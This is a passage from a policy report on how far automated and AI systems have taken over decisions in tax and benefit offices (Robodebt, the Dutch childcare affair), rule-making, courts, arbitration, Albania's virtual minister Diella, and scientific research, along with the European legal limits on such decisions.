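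Cost is another reason AGI might not lead organisations to replace people. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AI could count as AGI while costing five times as much as a person. In the invented example of the pump maker's invoice queries, where people cost €12 a case, a system costing €60 could meet the definition, but a sensible manager would not use it. Conversely, AI took over much of the code review at He and colleagues' company long before anyone could claim AGI, because the work had piled up and the tools were good enough.

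AI's success rate on single tasks is a poor guide to whether it can perform a function made up of many. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from descriptions of American jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just sufficient. At those rates, a function that needs ten such tasks in a row would succeed between 28% and 74% of the time, assuming mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. The study finds steady progress across many tasks at once and little sign of sudden jumps, though organisations could still hand over whole chains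 of tasks abruptly.

Forecasters could ask about institutions directly, such as when half of large manufacturers will place orders without a purchasing department, or when a country will first let software issue a building permit that no official has seen. Such questions would need a date, a count and a rule for deciding who had effective control. The answers would depend on legislatures and courts as much as on software.

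## Automated decisions in tax, benefits and licensing

Computers in the Netherlands were issuing student grants and speeding fines without an official seeing them well before chatbots were in common use. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two Dutch agencies reached that point. It covers large offices that decide thousands of routine cases under detailed law, and leaves out work such as teaching and nursing.

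### From officials to system designers

Officials originally awarded student grants using personal judgement. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials gave one girl less than a boy would have got because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of organisation a street-level bureaucracy.

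The agency got its first computers in the mid-1960s and used them only to store data and print decisions. But each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it, so a process that was formally at stage 2 was close to stage 3. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in great detail, and clerks typed in forms while the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call such an office a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students could enter their own data, the clerks began to disappear too, leaving a system-level bureaucracy of designers, managers, help-desk staff and a few lawyers who handle objections.

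Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why a driver had been speeding. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computers produce the fine. An official looks at the case only if the driver appeals. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law removed that power.

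Discretion in these agencies passed from officials to the people who turned the law into software and had to decide what its vague terms meant. The designers of the student finance system, for instance, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every case the system decides, not just the cases one official handles. Dutch politicians had approved the laws and the computer budgets, but they never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

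Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies, which found that decisions became legally much sounder when expert systems (programs that apply written rules) supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the assessment and officials relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the screen-level office may therefore be the worst of the three arrangements, which is a reason to be wary of stage 2, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

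How far an office can automate its decisions depends partly on how its law is written. If/then rules translate easily into software, and renewing a driving licence mostly follows such rules. A law that tells officials to weigh competing interests is harder to translate. Licensing a chemical plant, for example, means weighing jobs, safety and the neighbours' objections, so it would be hard to automate this way even if inspections cost nothing.

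### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, reclaimed welfare payments supposedly paid in error. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the scheme worked.

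The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that people declared to it with the earnings that employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year to investigate, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. People had to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

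The law based each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule with invented rates). A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$6,500. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Although she owes nothing, she is assessed as owing A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10% penalty.

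Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but Professor Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the inquiry, found that almost nobody with income earned a completely stable amount (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). The department had reason to know this before the scheme started. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the report*).

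Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A brief the minister signed in February 2015 still mentioned that the law would need to change. By March, officials had rewritten the proposal for the cabinet, removing any mention of averaging and claiming that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

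The department then went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, contacting as many people each week as staff had previously reviewed in a year. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had contacted the department. Many letters went to old addresses, and the department left out the compliance team's phone number to push people online. Its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but they now had to account for earnings up to five years back. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some first heard of their debt from a collection agency. The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023) reports that three agencies earned A$11.6 million from the scheme, although they recovered little more than ten cents in every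 dollar.

### Why complaints did not stop it

By January 2017 the press had covered many people with plainly wrong debts, and there were reports of a suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Several bodies could have stopped the averaging, but it continued for almost three more years.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice. Officials first withheld the 2014 warning, then gave him a false explanation of why it no longer applied. His April 2017 report found that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it to answer critics. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department did not appeal these decisions. It recalculated the debt of each person who had complained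 and kept using averaging for everyone else. Tribunal decisions at that level were not public, so other people could not rely on them.

An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that the law did not permit income averaging, and the Department of Social Services left that advice in draft. When a woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero to try to end the case. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. Shortly afterwards, a second case was settled, and the court declared that such evidence could not establish a debt.

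The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice* puts the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000, while the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. On the cost condition for handing a function to machines, the department had counted the savings on staff but ignored the losses from errors, which fell on other people until the courts became involved. Even the savings on staff were disappointing, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

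### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a family that loses its entitlement can suddenly owe a year's allowance or more. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs. The office also treated dual nationality as suspicious and stopped allowances without giving reasons.

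Software helped Dutch officials decide which childcare benefit claimants to suspect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that learned from past applications marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality raised it. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores but were not told why an application had scored highly. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to all their clients as a group, so the model accounts for only part of the harm.

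The office's treatment of families after they came under suspicion did more damage. It held that a parent who could not prove a small part of the required contribution had no right to any of the allowance. To use invented figures, a family that received €12,000 and fell €100 short in its own payments would have had to return all €12,000. If the office also decided that the parents had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they could not get an ordinary payment plan. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the affair left at least 10,000 people labelled as fraudsters, and that some of them lost their jobs, marriages, health and homes as a result.

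Parents who did not know what they had done wrong had little to put in an objection. Those who went to court faced judges who accepted the all-or-nothing rule, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020).

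The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, but redress has been slow. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at a second inquiry, were still fighting in February 2024 to get their children back from foster care. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that digitisation and budget cuts had reduced access to help for people who struggled with forms.

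The two scandals went wrong in different ways, though they are often told as one story about algorithms. Robodebt used a formula that contradicted the law, so a court could end it by ruling it unlawful. In the Dutch case, the courts endorsed the harsh rule and human officials applied it, so involving a person in each decision again would not have been enough.

### Where automation has worked

Denmark has automated income tax with far less trouble. Employers, banks and others report to the tax agency, which sends people a completed return that counts as accepted if they do nothing. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) studied a sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax agency thoroughly audited. Evasion was close to zero on income reported by third parties but substantial on income people reported themselves. The study was about underpaid tax, so it is weaker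 evidence on whether anyone paid too much.

Like the Danish tax system, Robodebt relied on employers' reports and took silence as agreement. The important difference is that income tax depends on income over the whole year, so an employer's annual total is the right number to use. The Australian benefit depended on income in each fortnight, which an annual total could not show. Danish taxpayers also check a return for the year that has just ended, when they probably still have their payslips.

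Automatic awards carry less risk because mistakes rarely leave anyone with a debt. Under Britain's Warm Home Discount, the government matches benefit records with energy suppliers' customer lists and takes £150 off winter bills. Most eligible households in England and Wales don't need to apply. In June 2025 the government announced an expansion that it expected would raise the total to around six million households. If the matching fails, a family misses £150 or gets £150 it should not have had. A missed payment matters to a poor household, and the family may not notice it.

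An office can use this difference to decide how much to delegate. It could let software grant every application that clearly qualifies, but send possible refusals and repayment demands to staff. Grants would then be at stage 3 and refusals at stage 1 or 2. The Dutch student grant agency did roughly the reverse, since an official looked at a case only after the student had objected. The people who most need help are often the least able to object.

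### What carries over to trained systems

Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic that a person could do on paper, so it was not AI in the sense used here, and the Dutch model was simple compared with current systems. A modern trained system might have detected that most people's earnings were irregular. Much of the harm also came from decisions that did not depend on software, such as misleading the cabinet or demanding the whole allowance back. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how accurate modern systems would be, but better evidence of what an office does with a system that saves money and makes mistakes.

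Outsiders would probably find it harder to identify faults in a trained AI system than in a simple rule. Anyone who understood the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme could explain in a sentence what was wrong with it, and charities, tribunal members and a law professor all did. The Royal Commission into the scheme recommended that government publish business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publishing a trained system's weights would achieve much less because people can't read them, so outsiders would have to test the system's results instead.

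The size of that test depends on how common the errors are. Because 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual ones, checking ten files would have exposed the problem. If a trained system gets one case in 1,000 wrong, say for seasonal workers who have recently divorced, an auditor needs to check about 3,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At that rate, an office that decides two million cases a year would get 2,000 of them wrong.

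Risk models can also skew the data used to train them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families make mistakes at the same rate of 5%. Officials check 400 families in the first group and 100 in the second, and find 20 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. A model trained on the number of mistakes found in each group would rate the first as four times as risky. Officials using it would then check more families in that group again, and so find more mistakes there. Checking some families at random would correct this, but it takes staff time to check families nobody suspects, and an office under pressure to save money may cut these checks first.

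Complaints, too, have to reach the people who control the system. Robodebt's managers had tribunal decisions that identified the error but used them only to correct individual cases. A trained system that learns only from completed cases can't distinguish a family that gave up and paid from one that owed the money.

Governments have so far been more cautious with AI agents. In January 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The plan was to start by guiding job seekers to work, training and suitable support. That is stage 1, because the person still chooses what to apply for and the agency still decides the claim. But if the assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they might not apply, and then there would be no refusal to appeal against.

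### Legal limits on automated decisions

European law has the most developed restrictions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

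Article 22 restricts public offices less than it first appears, because they mainly use its exception for decisions authorised by law. A parliament that wants automatic tax assessments can pass a law permitting them, as Germany's has. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions where a specific law permits them and the office has no discretion. The second condition is close to the line that Bovens and Zouridis drew between applying if/then rules and weighing interests. A German office could not use that provision to let software decide on a licence that requires weighing interests.

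The word "solely" meant that an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score for her probability of repaying. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this report's terms, the court considered effective control as well as formal authority. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a model like the Dutch one, which selected families for an official to examine, because selecting someone for a check may not count as a significant decision.

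The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before using such a system, public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and they must assign competent staff to oversee it.

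The Act only partly covers the functions in this record. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably cover the Dutch risk model but not Robodebt's formula. Its list of high-risk uses also omits ordinary tax assessment and most licensing. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a European family that loses a benefit because of a trained system has to rely mainly on Article 22, national administrative law and a court willing to examine how the office reached its decision.

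## AI in rule-making, courts and public office

German public authorities may let software decide a case alone only where they have no discretion. Ministers, judges and arbitrators have wide discretion. They often have to choose between several defensible answers, and their choice binds people who disagree. Governments, courts and arbitration bodies have nevertheless begun to use AI in this work, though they have handed over much less than the headlines suggest.

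### Drafting and cutting regulations

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency explains a rule it intends to make. One employee recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing. The department's general counsel told colleagues "We want good enough", and wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days.

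Under the plan, staff would correct Gemini's draft and send it to the White House office that reviews major rules. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that the law also requires the agency to publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule in detail, and that a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary. An official with legal authority still signs the rule. Drafting would therefore be at stage 2 and the decision to issue a rule at stage 1. The only known product so far is an unpublished aviation rule, which one employee told ProPublica about.

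Ascher's argument that the department wants AI to make policy goes beyond what has been reported. But staff may do little more than proofread when they have 30 days for work that used to take months or years. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create 'delete list' of federal regulations* (2025), which draws on documents leaked to the Washington Post, describes a tool that would examine 200,000 regulations and pick out those the law no longer required. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed to cut half of all regulations by January 2026, or roughly 500 a day. American agencies generally have to follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, so software could produce the list and the paperwork quickly but could not shorten the comment period or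 the lawsuits. The documents give a target but don't show that agencies repealed rules on this scale.

The United Arab Emirates wants AI to propose changes to its laws continuously. Its cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*, the AI system will track the laws' effects daily and regularly suggest updates. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports that officials hope to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

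A suggestion is stage 1, and the constitution leaves the later steps to people. The cabinet prepares a federal bill, the Federal National Council debates it and can propose amendments, the rulers of the seven emirates ratify it, and the president signs it. However, the council is largely advisory and voters choose only half its members, so few people outside the government could stop a bad suggestion the cabinet liked.

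### An arbitrator that writes drafts

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private third party decide it, and courts enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, opened an "AI arbitrator" to customers in November 2025. According to the Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide without hearing witnesses. Both parties have to opt in. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the Association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with advice from human arbitrators.

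The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues as the binding version (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). This is stage 2, and the name "AI arbitrator" overstates the system's role. A month before the launch, the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, so these figures can't come from cases brought to the new service. Hardly anything is known about take-up, though Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), which was written with the help of AI, mentions a first official case by March 2026.

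In its launch material, the Association does not say how often its human arbitrators change a draft or how long they spend on each one. Those two figures would show whether the human arbitrator still decides the case.

### AI judges against human ones

The best-known controlled comparison of AI and human judges is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant, which had swayed the human judges, did not.

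The 31 judges were split across four versions, an average of fewer than eight per version, so a few unusual judges could have changed the human result. Running GPT-4o more times makes only its own figures more precise. In a later experiment, on which country's or state's law applies to a dispute, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while AI models made no mistakes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner doubts this makes AI models better judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and that few people would want them as judges.

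AI models are also individually consistent but disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. A court that chose one of these systems would also be choosing a theory of contract, probably without knowing it, and the official who bought the software would have more influence on the law than most judges.

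Other tests found basic errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% on factual correctness but under 40% on legal reasoning. One examiner said of a written judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which is a problem for any scheme that relies on a busy person to check drafts. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones might well pass.

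*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared simulated trials with real ones. In one case, the simulated judge framed the dispute more clearly than the human judge had and kept the debate focused. It was weaker at ensuring that evidence was examined lawfully, doing better than the human judge in only 55% of cases. The simulated prosecutor did better than the human prosecutor at lawful questioning in only 40% of cases, and in one trial it asked leading questions that the simulated judge should have stopped.

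China's Supreme People's Court ruled in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide for them, and that the judge remains responsible for the judgment. This keeps adjudication at stage 1. The same document encourages software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. These warnings can catch a careless or corrupt judge. But if judges have to justify every deviation to a superior and never have to justify conforming, the software may in effect decide many of the cases they sign. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares China with Brazil and the United States, and separates core judicial work from court management and dealings with the public. A court can, for example, fully automate its scheduling without giving up any judicial power.

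American judges are at stage 1 too. Surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way. One appeals judge openly asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though his answer did not determine the case.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He promised that decisions on public tenders would pass from the ministries "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. He said this would make tenders completely free of corruption. The Express Tribune reported that the government gave no details of human oversight.

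A week later Rama gave the avatar the floor in parliament, and the session broke up within minutes amid shouting. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reports the avatar's argument that the constitution does not speak of "chromosomes, of flesh or blood". But the constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only adult citizens are. Diella has the title of minister, but the formal authority is Rama's. The president's decree put him in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister, and DW also describes him as directly responsible for it. A human minister gets a different kind of decree, such as the one reprinted in 24-ore's *Adea Pirdeni emërohet në krye të Ministrisë së Administratës Publike* (2026), which names a person, appoints her to a ministry and cites the constitutional articles that allow it.

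Diella started in January 2025, before it was named a minister, as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reports that it had helped to issue 36,600 documents by September. A later video message, printed in 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, gives more than 160,000 documents and three million interactions. All these figures come from the government. People tell the assistant what they need, and it opens the right service and helps with the forms, which is stage 1. The video message presents procurement as a new task that Diella will contribute to. There is no confirmed case of Diella awarding a contract, so the one function that Rama promised to transfer has not been shown to reach even stage 1.

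Since then, most news about Diella has come from the courts. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, is claiming €1 million. She says she agreed to their use for the website's assistant, but not for a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella but let Bisha's case go ahead. Tirana Times reports that the director of the agency that developed Diella was among those arrested in an operation against an alleged criminal group. A year after the announcement, the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

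Nobody has proved these allegations, but they point to a weakness in Rama's idea, which is that the people who configure the software could still take bribes. The software would apply whatever weights they chose in the same way to every bidder. Suppose one bidder scores 90 for price and 60 for experience, and another scores 75 and 85. If price counts for 60% and experience for 40%, the second bidder wins by 79 to 78. If an official changes the weights to 70% and 30%, the first wins by 81 to 78.

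### What the law asks of a public decision

Albania's difficulty with Diella is common, because the law usually gives public power to particular people or bodies. American statutes give the power to issue transport rules to the Secretary of Transportation or another official. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges. Even in private arbitration, French law requires the arbitrator of a domestic dispute to be a natural person. A ministry can buy software to help these people, but giving their authority to something else requires legislation, and sometimes a constitutional amendment.

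Officials and judges also have to give reasons. AI systems write reasons fluently, but Posner warns that these may not be what produced the answer. He admits that human judges' published reasoning also often differs from how they decided. A written record helps outsiders check decisions, and AI could make that record less complete. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports US National Archives guidance that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the rules on keeping records. If officials read that phrase broadly, a court might never learn that software had suggested the main argument for a rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials already warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI.

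People affected by a decision often have a right to be heard, but that right is worth little unless someone who can change the decision considers what they say. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that courts should not normally probe how an official had reached a decision. Judges reviewing a rule therefore study the documents and seldom ask how long the official spent on them. Voters can also punish a government for what its ministers do. Albanians can vote Rama out of office over Diella's decisions, although Diella itself has no seat, salary or reputation to lose.

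### A rule that meets every requirement

Software could gain effective control of rule-making even while an agency follows the required procedures. In a hypothetical case, a transport ministry proposes that lorries have their brakes inspected every 12 months, and receives 40,000 comments. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours. The ministry has three lawyers and one month, or about 500 working hours, so an AI system sorts the comments into 60 themes, drafts a reply to each theme and writes a 300-page justification for the rule.

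Several hauliers wrote that road salt ruins brakes within six months in cold regions. The system files their letters under "concerns about cost" because they also mention prices. The lawyers read the 60 summaries and a few hundred letters, correct some citations and recommend the rule, which the minister signs after asking two good questions.

Nobody with authority considered a six-month interval, even though the ministry published its proposal, took comments and gave reasons, the minister used her own legal power, and a court can review the rule. A haulier could sue, and a court might well send the rule back because the ministry had ignored a serious objection, but someone would first have to find one missing point in 300 pages and pay a lawyer to argue about it. It would cost less for the ministry's lawyers to read a random sample of letters before they see any summaries, and to have the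 system write the best case for a different interval. Either step would use some of the time the ministry wanted to save.

### Consistency, speed and someone to answer

The case for using AI here anyway is strongest where people now get no decision at all. Suppose a small builder has a 60% chance of winning a €15,000 claim, which makes it worth €9,000 on average. If arbitration costs her €10,000, she drops the claim. If the cost falls by 35% to €6,500, the claim is worth pursuing. Courts with long queues could use AI to help many people in her position. Consistency is another reason to use it, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is free that day.

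But applying a rule consistently is only good if the rule is good. When human judges disagree, their conflicting rulings show higher courts where the law is unclear, and a sympathetic judge sometimes exposes a rule that works badly. If every court in a country used the same model, an appeal would add little, because the higher court would miss the same things as the lower court.

Posner's own objection concerns close cases, where the law supports either side. He would rather have a person make what is effectively a coin toss, because people can then argue about the result. A person's choice is no more accurate in such cases, but whoever decides them exercises power over the loser, and a person can be questioned, criticised and, in some offices, removed. The objection is weaker for officials who are already hard to hold to account. Federal judges serve for life, and American courts overturn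 arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding his powers.

Answerability therefore matters more for some of these functions than for others. Two companies that agree to let software settle a €15,000 invoice dispute have accepted the risk themselves, and they could reasonably go to stage 3 where the law allows it. A lorry driver never agreed to the brake rule and can't opt out of it. He has a vote, a right to comment and a minister who has to defend the rule, but these protect him only if the minister, or someone who answers to her, actually made the choice.

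## Research carried out by AI systems

Research findings, unlike regulations, are not binding, and few laws restrict who may do research. AI therefore faces fewer legal obstacles here than in courts and ministries. Whether people can tell good research from bad, and how much effort that takes, matters more than these obstacles. A research project has roughly five steps: choosing a question, forming hypotheses, running an experiment or finding a proof, analysing the results, and writing them up. AI has taken over much more of some steps than of others.

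Robots were already doing part of the work of scientific research in the 2000s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a machine that studied yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who helped build Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Its successor, Eve, screened chemical compounds for early drug discovery and used the results of each round to choose the next. Each machine worked in a narrow field that people had set up for it.

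### A system that attempts every step

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers, does machine-learning research, where experiments usually run entirely on computers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A person names a subfield, and the system proposes ideas and discards any that are too close to papers in a literature database. It then writes code, runs many variants of an experiment, develops the most promising ones and takes notes. It writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section, and an automated reviewer scores the result.

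With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored below it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two out of three typical papers.

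People also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not edit the papers. The team's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The trial shows that AI could produce a complete paper in 2025, but not that it could do so reliably or recognise its best work.

### Choosing the question

In most trials, people choose the question or at least the theme. King still thinks people are better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) similarly expect people to decide which questions are meaningful, while AI excels at extending and recombining existing ideas, which they think covers most published papers. Both views are opinions of researchers who build such systems rather than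 test results.

Mathematics may already be an exception. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, so outsiders can't tell how far the model has taken over choosing questions.

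### Forming hypotheses

Many systems divide the work of forming hypotheses among several agents. Jimenez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one agent proposes a model, a second looks for inconsistencies, a third tests predictions against data and a fourth coordinates the rest. Their own system, Denario, worked out which hidden symmetries keep certain theories of gravity well behaved. King reports that in biomedicine, Co-Scientist's agents generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. Debate can remove weak ideas with little effort, but a biological hypothesis that survives it still needs a laboratory test.

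It can also be hard to establish who came up with a hypothesis. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have supplied a decisive idea or mainly restated what the group had nearly worked out. Settling this would require comparing the group's earlier notes with the full record of what it told Claude.

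A test that avoids this problem gives agents a question that specialists have studied but not published on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

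The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small datasets that were artificial or picked by hand, dropped them too soon and settled for less interesting hypotheses. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours.

### Running experiments

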